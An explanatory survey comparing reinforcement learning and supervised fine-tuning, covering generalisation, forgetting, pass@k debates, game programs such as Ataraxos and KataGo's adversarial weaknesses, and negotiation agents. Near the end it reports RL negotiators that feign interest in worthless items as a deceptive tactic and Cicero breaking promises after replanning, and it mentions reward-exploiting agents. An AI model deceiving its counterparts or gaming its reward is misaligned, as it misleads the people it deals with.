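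One remedy for compounding error is to let the imitator act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result by Ross and others that such *on-policy* data, meaning data from the learner's own behaviour, can give better performance even when the same expert supplies the answers. The method needs no reward. Compounding error therefore comes from training only on situations the expert encountered, and supervised learning can avoid it by including those the learner encounters.

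Foster, Block and Misra replied in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that even plain imitation can avoid errors that grow with the length of the task. Their result requires that the total return has a limited range, and that the network can represent the expert's behaviour and learn it from a reasonable number of examples.

If a task gives a single point for success at the end, a ruined run loses 1 point however long it is, so the bound falls from $εT^2$ to $εT$. If the same rule applies at every step, longer demonstrations contain more examples of it. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps bring the error rate down to 0.1% per step. About 10% of the imitator's runs will then contain a mistake. Demonstrations of 200 steps contain twice as many examples, and if that halves the error rate to 0.05%, about 10% of the imitator's 200-step runs will still contain a mistake.

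Imitation can therefore still work for long tasks. The argument is weaker when each stage of a task needs a different skill, because a longer demonstration then adds new skills to learn as well as more examples. The argument also doesn't help if the expert acted on information that the imitator can't see.

### New rules and old skills in language models

Developers adapt pretrained language models with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), RL, or both. In SFT, a model learns to reproduce example responses. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how well each method prepares a model for changes in a task. They first gave some SFT to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that can read images. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

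In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, choosing compass directions in training and turns such as "left" and "right" in the test. Chu and colleagues also tested the model with a new card colour and new cities while keeping the rules the same.

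| What changed in the test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Type of direction, street as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Type of direction, street as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The card-game figures are success rates, while the figures for the new type of direction are percentages of steps that were correct. SFT made the model worse in every test and RL made it better, but the size of the RL improvement varied a lot. With new card values, the RL-trained copy still failed about 85% of the time, so "generalizes" somewhat overstates that result.

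The gains also depended on how many rounds of checking the RL setup allowed. A checking program gave the model feedback, which it could use to revise its answer. With ten rounds, performance on the new card values rose by 5.99 percentage points, but with one round it rose by only 0.48. This suggests that practice in correcting mistakes was important to the gains.

RL also needed the earlier SFT. Without it, every run failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the checker could not extract an answer. Chu and colleagues also found that RL could not restore performance under the new rule in a copy of the model overtrained with SFT. The experiments support using a moderate amount of SFT followed by RL, although the paper's title contrasts the two methods.

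Shenfeld and colleagues tested how learning a new task through RL or SFT affects a model's other skills. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. For a fair comparison, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared forgetting between RL and SFT models that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained with RL kept their old skills almost unchanged, while those trained with SFT forgot a substantial amount as they improved on the new task, most of all in mathematics.

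Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and RL strengthens the ones the model already tends to give. They studied this with a small network that had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even image. Suppose it sees an even digit and answers "4" with a probability of 30%, "8" with 10% and some odd digit with 60%. If training keeps only the correct answers in their original proportions, the network will answer "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25% of the time. If a supervised dataset uses "8" as the label, training pushes the network towards answering "8" every time. Both policies are always right, but the second is much further from the original. Its distance is 2.30, compared with 0.92 for the first, as measured by KL, the measure of distance between probability distributions that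 RLHF also uses.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the correct answers gives the closest distribution that is always right. They also found that how far a network had moved on the new task predicted how much it forgot. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. They didn't establish why a larger move causes more forgetting, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

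### Whether RL adds new abilities

If RL mainly strengthens answers that a model already gives, it may not be able to teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this for RL with verifiable rewards by comparing models with the *base models* they came from, which had not yet had this training. Their measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

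$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of tries and another in 2%, and suppose RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0%. With one try per problem, the average rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL model solves only one. Whether RL made the model better depends on how many tries the user can run and whether there is a way to identify the correct answer among them.

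Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models did better with one try, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when both had 128 tries. In another experiment, the one-try success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in 256 tries fell.

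A model can reach a correct final answer by luck, and this matters more when it gets hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them, so luck doesn't seem to explain the result. Their evidence that the base model could have written the RL model's solutions is weaker, because that analysis covered only two problems.

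*Distillation*, in which a model learns by SFT from a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model even with many tries. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported in its R1 paper that small models gained more from distillation than from direct training with RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also notes that distillation can beat RL in relatively small models, but adds that the weaker generalisation of SFT may limit this approach.

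A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit about each attempt, whereas a written solution shows every step. For a small model that rarely succeeds by itself, the written solution is much more useful. But R1 had learned through RL, so distillation passes on what RL achieved in a larger model. Distillation can't replace RL when there is no stronger model to learn from.

Several papers from 2026 dispute how general the findings of Yue and colleagues are. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during RL, both in a set similar to the training problems and on a separate benchmark. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total number of solvable problems did not reflect these gains. Training only on problems with no correct answers in eight tries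 raised that total above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

This is good evidence against the claim that RL never adds anything, although failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve it. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of tries has a 77% chance of failing all 256. With another 256 tries, the unchanged base model would solve about 23% of such problems, so a count of new abilities has to allow for these.

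*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) relates the losses to the answer a model gives most often. RL helps when that answer is correct, but it can do harm when the model gives the correct answer less often than a wrong one. If a model solves a problem in 2% of tries, only about 15% of groups of eight answers will contain a correct one. The other groups teach it nothing about that problem, while training on other problems keeps changing the same network, so the rare correct answer can disappear. Repeated tries would have helped most on these problems.

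*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position. It points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution has 40 steps and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. It then succeeds about once in 1.6 million tries. If RL raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model succeeds in about 13% of tries. It can now solve a problem that it practically never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

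So part of the dispute is about definitions. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so no solution is strictly absent from the base model. RL can change whether a solution turns up within a realistic number of tries. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the networks' internals instead and concluded that RL changes which answers the model gives, but not how it represents errors in arithmetic. This result supports the sceptics, but only for arithmetic.

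Researchers also disagree about how much training a fair test needs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites the ProRL project, which argued that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped too early. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the base model, using a curriculum, or planned sequence of tasks. The survey concludes that RL mostly sharpens a model's choices on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

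Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL could no longer solve some problems that the base model could, and this finding is solid for the models and training runs they tested. On the evidence so far, their stronger conclusion, that the base model sets a limit on what RL can achieve, no longer looks right as a general rule. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

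### A shortcut without a reward

Supervised systems, like RL systems, can find unintended ways to score well. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a network could improve its predictions by recognising where a scan came from.

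Zech and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on scans from both places reached 0.931 on new scans from those places, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital system alone reached 0.861 on the first test. Networks could also identify where a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time.

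To test more directly whether the pneumonia network used the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both places had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the original two. When one place had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score improved for those two places but not for Indiana.

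Despite the shortcut, the network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than networks trained only on NIH scans (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai scans (0.756). These figures are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also warned that they could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

The failure resembles that of the video-game agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. In both cases, two rules gave the same result during training but different results later. RL adds a further risk: an agent's actions influence the situations it meets, so it can move towards those in which its reward is wrong. A pneumonia classifier can use a flaw in its dataset, but it can't influence how many of its patients come from Mount Sinai.

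### Separating the objective from the data

Several methods fall between SFT and RL. The table separates who produces the answers from what training does with them.

| Method | Who produces the answers | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert examples | An expert | Reinforces every answer |
| Distillation | A stronger model | Reinforces every answer |
| Expert corrections | An expert, in situations the learner reached | Reinforces every answer |
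| SFT on the model's own correct answers | The model | Reinforces answers that pass a check |
| Group-relative RL | The model | Reinforces better answers and weakens worse ones |

Shenfeld and colleagues used this kind of separation to find out why RL forgets less. On the science questions, they compared ordinary SFT and group-relative RL with two hybrids. One trained the model on its own correct answers without penalising the wrong ones, and it behaved like RL. The other trained the model on outside answers, including wrong ones to avoid, and it behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from the source of the answers rather than from learning from failures. In the digit experiment, SFT forgot less than RL when the researchers chose the labels closest to the network's existing predictions. When SFT used answers from an RL-trained network, it forgot about as much as RL did.

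AlphaGo's designers found a similar effect of the training data when they trained a network to predict the winner from a position. When they used positions from complete human games, the network memorised the results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then kept the same objective but used 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the errors became 0.226 and 0.234.

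AlphaGo Zero shows that learning from examples and learning from consequences can have nearly the same objective. Its network learned to predict which moves a search program would choose and who would win, rather than to maximise a reward directly. The designers used almost the same formula to train a network on human games, but AlphaGo Zero's training moves came from the search instead of from people. The search, guided by the network, usually found better moves than the network did alone, so each round of training gave the next search a better network to guide it.

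But a learner that trains on its own behaviour also needs something to select the better answers. If a model trains on everything it writes, good or bad, the average change is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from every return makes no difference on average. A check that keeps the correct answers, or a search that finds stronger moves, shifts the average change towards better behaviour. Training also reinforces any wrong answers that the check accepts.

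## Competitive games: matches against people and programs

The comparisons on Go matched one network against another. Designers also test a finished program against leading human players and other programs to find out how strong it is.

### From backgammon to six-player poker

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its network estimated how likely each side was to win from a position, and training moved each estimate towards the estimate for the next position, much as Q-learning does. The only reward came from the result of the game. One version, trained on 1.5 million games, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

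AlphaGo, which learned from expert games and then from self-play, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, later beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

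In the video game StarCraft II, players act in real time and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned to imitate human games, then played in a "league" of many agents, where it learned mainly from wins and losses. Some agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others, so that the main agents would learn to fix them. On the game's official server, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, though it did not overtake the very best.

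OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters fight over a map for about 45 minutes. Winning alone would have been a very delayed reward, so the designers added points for events such as killing an enemy or collecting gold. They also shared these points within the team. If character $i$ earned $r_i$ and the team's average was $\bar{r}$, the character received

$$r_i' = (1-\tau)\, r_i + \tau\, \bar{r}$$

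If one character earns 5 points and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 1. At τ = 0.2, the first character receives 4.2 and each teammate 0.2. At τ = 1, all five receive 1. A low τ makes credit assignment easier, because each character's reward depends mostly on its own actions, while a high τ removes the incentive to take gold that a teammate could use better. The designers raised τ during training. They also subtracted the other team's average, so that neither team could gain from both collecting a lot of points. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, with a restricted choice of characters.

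Pluribus, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook presented in 2019, plays six-player poker. It learned by playing against copies of itself, using counterfactual regret minimisation instead of standard RL, and it searched ahead during play. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands, after a correction for luck. With six players, minimising regret does not guarantee an equilibrium, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results.

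### A world champion at Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other player's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the weaker one leaves the board. A player can arrange their pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. The best earlier methods for games with hidden information need more computation as this number grows, so they were impractical for Stratego.

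DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, a Stratego website. DeepNash had won 42 of the 50 games its designers counted. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that these games were a weak test. Most of the strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

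Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a program that learned from the results of 163 million games against itself. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Each is a *policy-value network*, which outputs the probabilities of the available choices and a prediction of who will win. The prediction helps show whether a move turned out better or worse than expected, and training concentrates on the moves where this difference is largest.

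Training pulls the program's policy towards a fixed policy, as in magnetic mirror descent. For moves, the fixed policy picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Because a weaker pull requires smaller steps, Sokota and colleagues started with a strong pull and large steps and reduced both during training. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but its play became too predictable. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. When they weakened the pull too slowly, the program remained weak.

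After this training, a third network, the *belief network*, learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. In self-play the true answers are available, so this is supervised learning. During a match, Ataraxos uses the networks together to choose each move:

1. The belief network generates many plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program simulates how the game might continue from those arrangements, with the move network playing both sides for up to 40 moves.
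3. The network predicts the winner from the positions reached, and the average prediction is the estimated value of the candidate move.
4. The program makes one more update of the kind it used in training, for the current decision only, and picks a move at random from the updated probabilities.

Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and the fixed policy gives each 50%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If B scores 0.02 higher than A in the simulations, the formula for magnetic mirror descent, with the settings Ataraxos used, raises B's probability to about 63%. If B scores 0.1 higher, its probability rises to about 98%.

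The update also penalises moving away from the network's original probabilities. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with guesses about hidden pieces that assume random play | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for moving away from the network | 1733 |

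Without the penalty, the program played much worse with search than with no search. The opponent in the simulations plays like the program itself, so an unrestricted search finds moves that exploit the quirks of Ataraxos's own network but fail against other opponents.

In the main test, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Sokota and colleagues told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two players were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about 0.026% of the time. That calculation treats the games as independent, which they weren't, but only Niemeijer could learn from each game. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the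 2025 world championship.

This is much better evidence than DeepNash's games on Gravon, because a top player knew what he was facing and had a reason to look for weaknesses. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works, as DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Part of the saving came from a faster simulator, and part from needing only about a thirtieth as many games.

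### The same design in other games

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for Barrage, a version of Stratego with 8 pieces per player. The network without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The closest was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, the program beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had learned a good deal about its style.

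In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, and have to give each other hints. With two players, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 out of 25 points and got a perfect score in 77.5% of games. It got a perfect score in 89.9% of games with three players and 58.1% with five. These were the best results so far for each number of players. But all the players were copies of the same program, so the scores don't show how well it would cooperate with a person who gives hints differently.

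In dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, one player competes against a team of two. Ataraxos beat the strongest earlier program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.2 points per game over 10,000 deals, with each program playing both sides. The comparison included no human players, so it does not establish that Ataraxos is superhuman.

### A strategy game from wins and losses alone

In the online game Generals.io, two players build up armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. They see only their own cells and the ones next to them, and both move every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program with a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for games unfinished after 2,048 turns. They used no human games and no extra rewards for progress. Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI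 Five, the program trained only against its current self, not a pool of opponents.

An untrained program moves at random and almost never finds an enemy general at least 17 steps away, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this exploration problem by starting the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increasing the distance in stages to 17 to 28 steps. Each new stage began when the program won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

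They added a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. In matches they used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Averaging has no theoretical guarantee of helping, but from round 4,000 on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by an average of 65 Elo points, or an expected score of about 59%.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program played in the game's public ranking for two months and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, 189 games to 67. Against shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating of that period, it won 32 games to 18.

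The result against Mithraaaa is very unlikely to be luck. The other result is less certain, since a player of equal strength would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. Straka and colleagues recalculated the ratings of every ranked player in six ways. The program came first each time, although one calculation left a 25% chance that someone else was at least as strong. The half-second turns may also help a program, which can work out a move every time.

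An earlier program by Straka and Schmid used potential-based shaping to reward progress during the game. In a new comparison, programs with shaping led those without it by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48. The shrinking lead fits the theory of shaping, but the comparison stopped before the lead disappeared, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of program would end up equally strong.

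### Exact rewards and fast simulators

For Ataraxos and the Generals.io program, the reward matched what the designers wanted, because the rules of the game determine who wins. OpenAI Five's extra points only approximated the goal of winning, but its designers could count wins to check whether the points helped. A developer who trains a language model to give helpful answers has no equally exact measure of success.

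The matches therefore show that RL can produce very strong play when the score exactly matches the designer's aim, but not that a program would behave well if the score only approximated that aim. A program that is better at raising such a score can do more harm, as with the program that learned to pad its answers.

Programs can also practice unusually fast in these games. At 20 minutes a game, people would need about 6,200 years to play Ataraxos's 163 million games one after another. The Generals.io simulator can process up to 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor, not counting the time the network needs to choose moves. Straka and colleagues checked the simulator against 10,000 recorded games, and it reproduced all of them. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

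A program's skill also depends on the rules it trained under. Programs were far stronger than people at ordinary chess long before Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented Obscuro as the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. This variant uses the same pieces, but players see only part of the board and also have to reason about what their opponent knows, so the program needed new search methods.

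### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, but a program can search for one over many more. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

They kept KataGo fixed and trained an *adversary* against it, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's parameters and could make only legal moves.

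The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it learned a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

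This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 *visits*, or steps of search, per move. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

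People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, which the trained adversary beat in only 6.1% of games. The adversary's attack therefore depended more on the details of KataGo's play than Pelrine's did.

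An equilibrium strategy would at least break even against the adversary if the two alternated colours, so self-play had made KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents without bringing it close to an equilibrium. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one of every 100,000 games against itself. Training will do little to correct the mistake because it affects so few games. But an opponent who can steer almost every game into such a position will win nearly all of them.

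### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trap was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo that had been trained this way, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the trap.

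Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The figure for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
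|---|---|---|
| Practice from trap positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from trap positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from trap positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
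| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

One of the attackers against the December 2023 version found a new weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from capturing a stone in return. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an attacker against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that attacker. After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against every attacker it had trained against. A separately trained attacker still beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. That attacker also used a ring. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not learn a rule that covered them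 all.

The third defence changed the type of network to test whether that caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top professionals when given enough search, but the trap worked against it too. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, although their experiments don't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

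The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at the same setting. Protecting KataGo against one known attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. A complete defence may therefore be possible if KataGo can practise against enough different attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested official versions of KataGo only up to May 2024, so later versions may resist attacks better.

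Suggested defences include finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can practise against many more of them, or using training methods that aim for an equilibrium, such as DeepNash's. Another option is to keep updating the program while opponents look for weaknesses. In all of these experiments, the attackers had an advantage because they trained against a program that stayed the same.

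## Negotiation and other mixed-motive games: experiments

In a negotiation, unlike in Go, both sides can lose, because either can walk away. An agent trained with RL therefore has to balance pushing for a better deal against the risk of getting no deal. The balance it learns depends on how the reward scores a failed negotiation and on who the agent practises against.

### Books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained networks at Facebook to bargain in ordinary English. They first collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls between them. Each person had private values for the items, which totaled 10 points. Both people got 0 points if they failed to agree or reported different agreements.

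A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then trained a copy with RL, using its points at the end of each negotiation as the reward. The copy negotiated against the original network, which stayed fixed. When they let both networks learn, the conversations drifted away from human language. The reward counted only points, so two agents that could interpret each other's messages lost no points by writing strange English.

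To limit the drift from human language, Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and added an ordinary imitation update after every four RL updates, but some drift remained. The imitation model's uncertainty about the next word in a human message was about the same as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely words, compared with 5.9 for the RL model.

They also tried planning. Before each message, the program wrote ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. The table gives each version's average points, counting a failed negotiation as 0 except in the last column.

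| Version | Points against the imitator | Points against people | Deals with people | Points per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| RL with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

RL improved results greatly against the imitator, but against people it got only slightly more from each deal and made fewer deals, so its overall average fell. Lewis and colleagues describe the RL agents as better than the supervised ones at negotiating with people. That is true only if failed negotiations don't count or if the measure is the gap between the agent's score and its partner's. The people also scored lower, averaging 5.8 points against the imitator and 4.2 against RL with planning.

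A likely reason is that the agent practised against a partner that gave in too easily. Holding out worked well against that partner, but people gave in less readily.

Lewis and colleagues also found conversations in which an agent pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as a concession. Suppose a ball is worth 6 points to the agent and a book 0, while its partner wants the book. If the agent asks for both and then concedes the book, it may get the ball in return without losing any points.

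Nobody programmed this tactic. The people in the dataset were generally honest, so the imitator gave deceptive messages a low probability, but these messages could still lead to high scores. The examples show that agents optimised for points can deceive, but not how often they did.

### Cicero and human allies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Before each turn they exchange private messages, then all submit their moves at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but no promise is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the full game with people.

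Self-play alone is a poor way to train a program that needs human allies. The program has to act in ways its allies understand, but copies of it playing each other can settle on conventions that no person follows. Bakhtin and colleagues cite their earlier work on Diplomacy without messages, in which a self-play method reached superhuman strength in two-player versions but did poorly in games with several people.

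Their solution was to keep the program's planning close to human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, describe a method for this from the same research group. They first train an *anchor policy* τ to imitate people. Each player $i$ in the program's calculation then maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

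where $u_i$ is the player's expected reward, given the policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, and λ sets how much it costs to depart from human play. This is the penalty that developers use in RLHF, except that here the program assumes that the other players are anchored as well.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth 1 point more. At λ = 1, the best policy plays B 23% of the time, and at λ = 0.25 it plays B 86% of the time. If people choose B only once in 1,000 games, the best policy plays it 5% of the time even at λ = 0.25. The planner can therefore improve on human habits but seldom makes a move that would confuse an ally.

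Planning of this kind can make a program play more like a person, because strong players also plan ahead. In chess, a network trained to imitate players rated around 1900 predicted their moves correctly 53.2% of the time, and adding an anchored search raised this to 54.3%. With some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of games against the plain network and still predicted human moves better. In Diplomacy without messages, Jacob and colleagues built a player that was much stronger than the imitator and predicted human moves just as accurately.

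In Cicero, RL trained the part that evaluates positions and plans moves, again with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. The messages came from a language model trained by imitation, not RL, on 40,408 online games. Bakhtin and colleagues labelled each message in those games with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient. During play, the planner supplied the moves and the language model wrote a message to fit them. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version given the game state but not the planned moves.

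Cicero based its messages on the move it planned to make at the time. This made it more honest and easier to coordinate with, but its messages could also warn a victim of an attack, so filters blocked some of them. But Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so it could still promise a move it planned to make, then change its plan and break the promise.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where the other players didn't know it was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. These results show that Cicero was a strong player, but not how much its conversation contributed.

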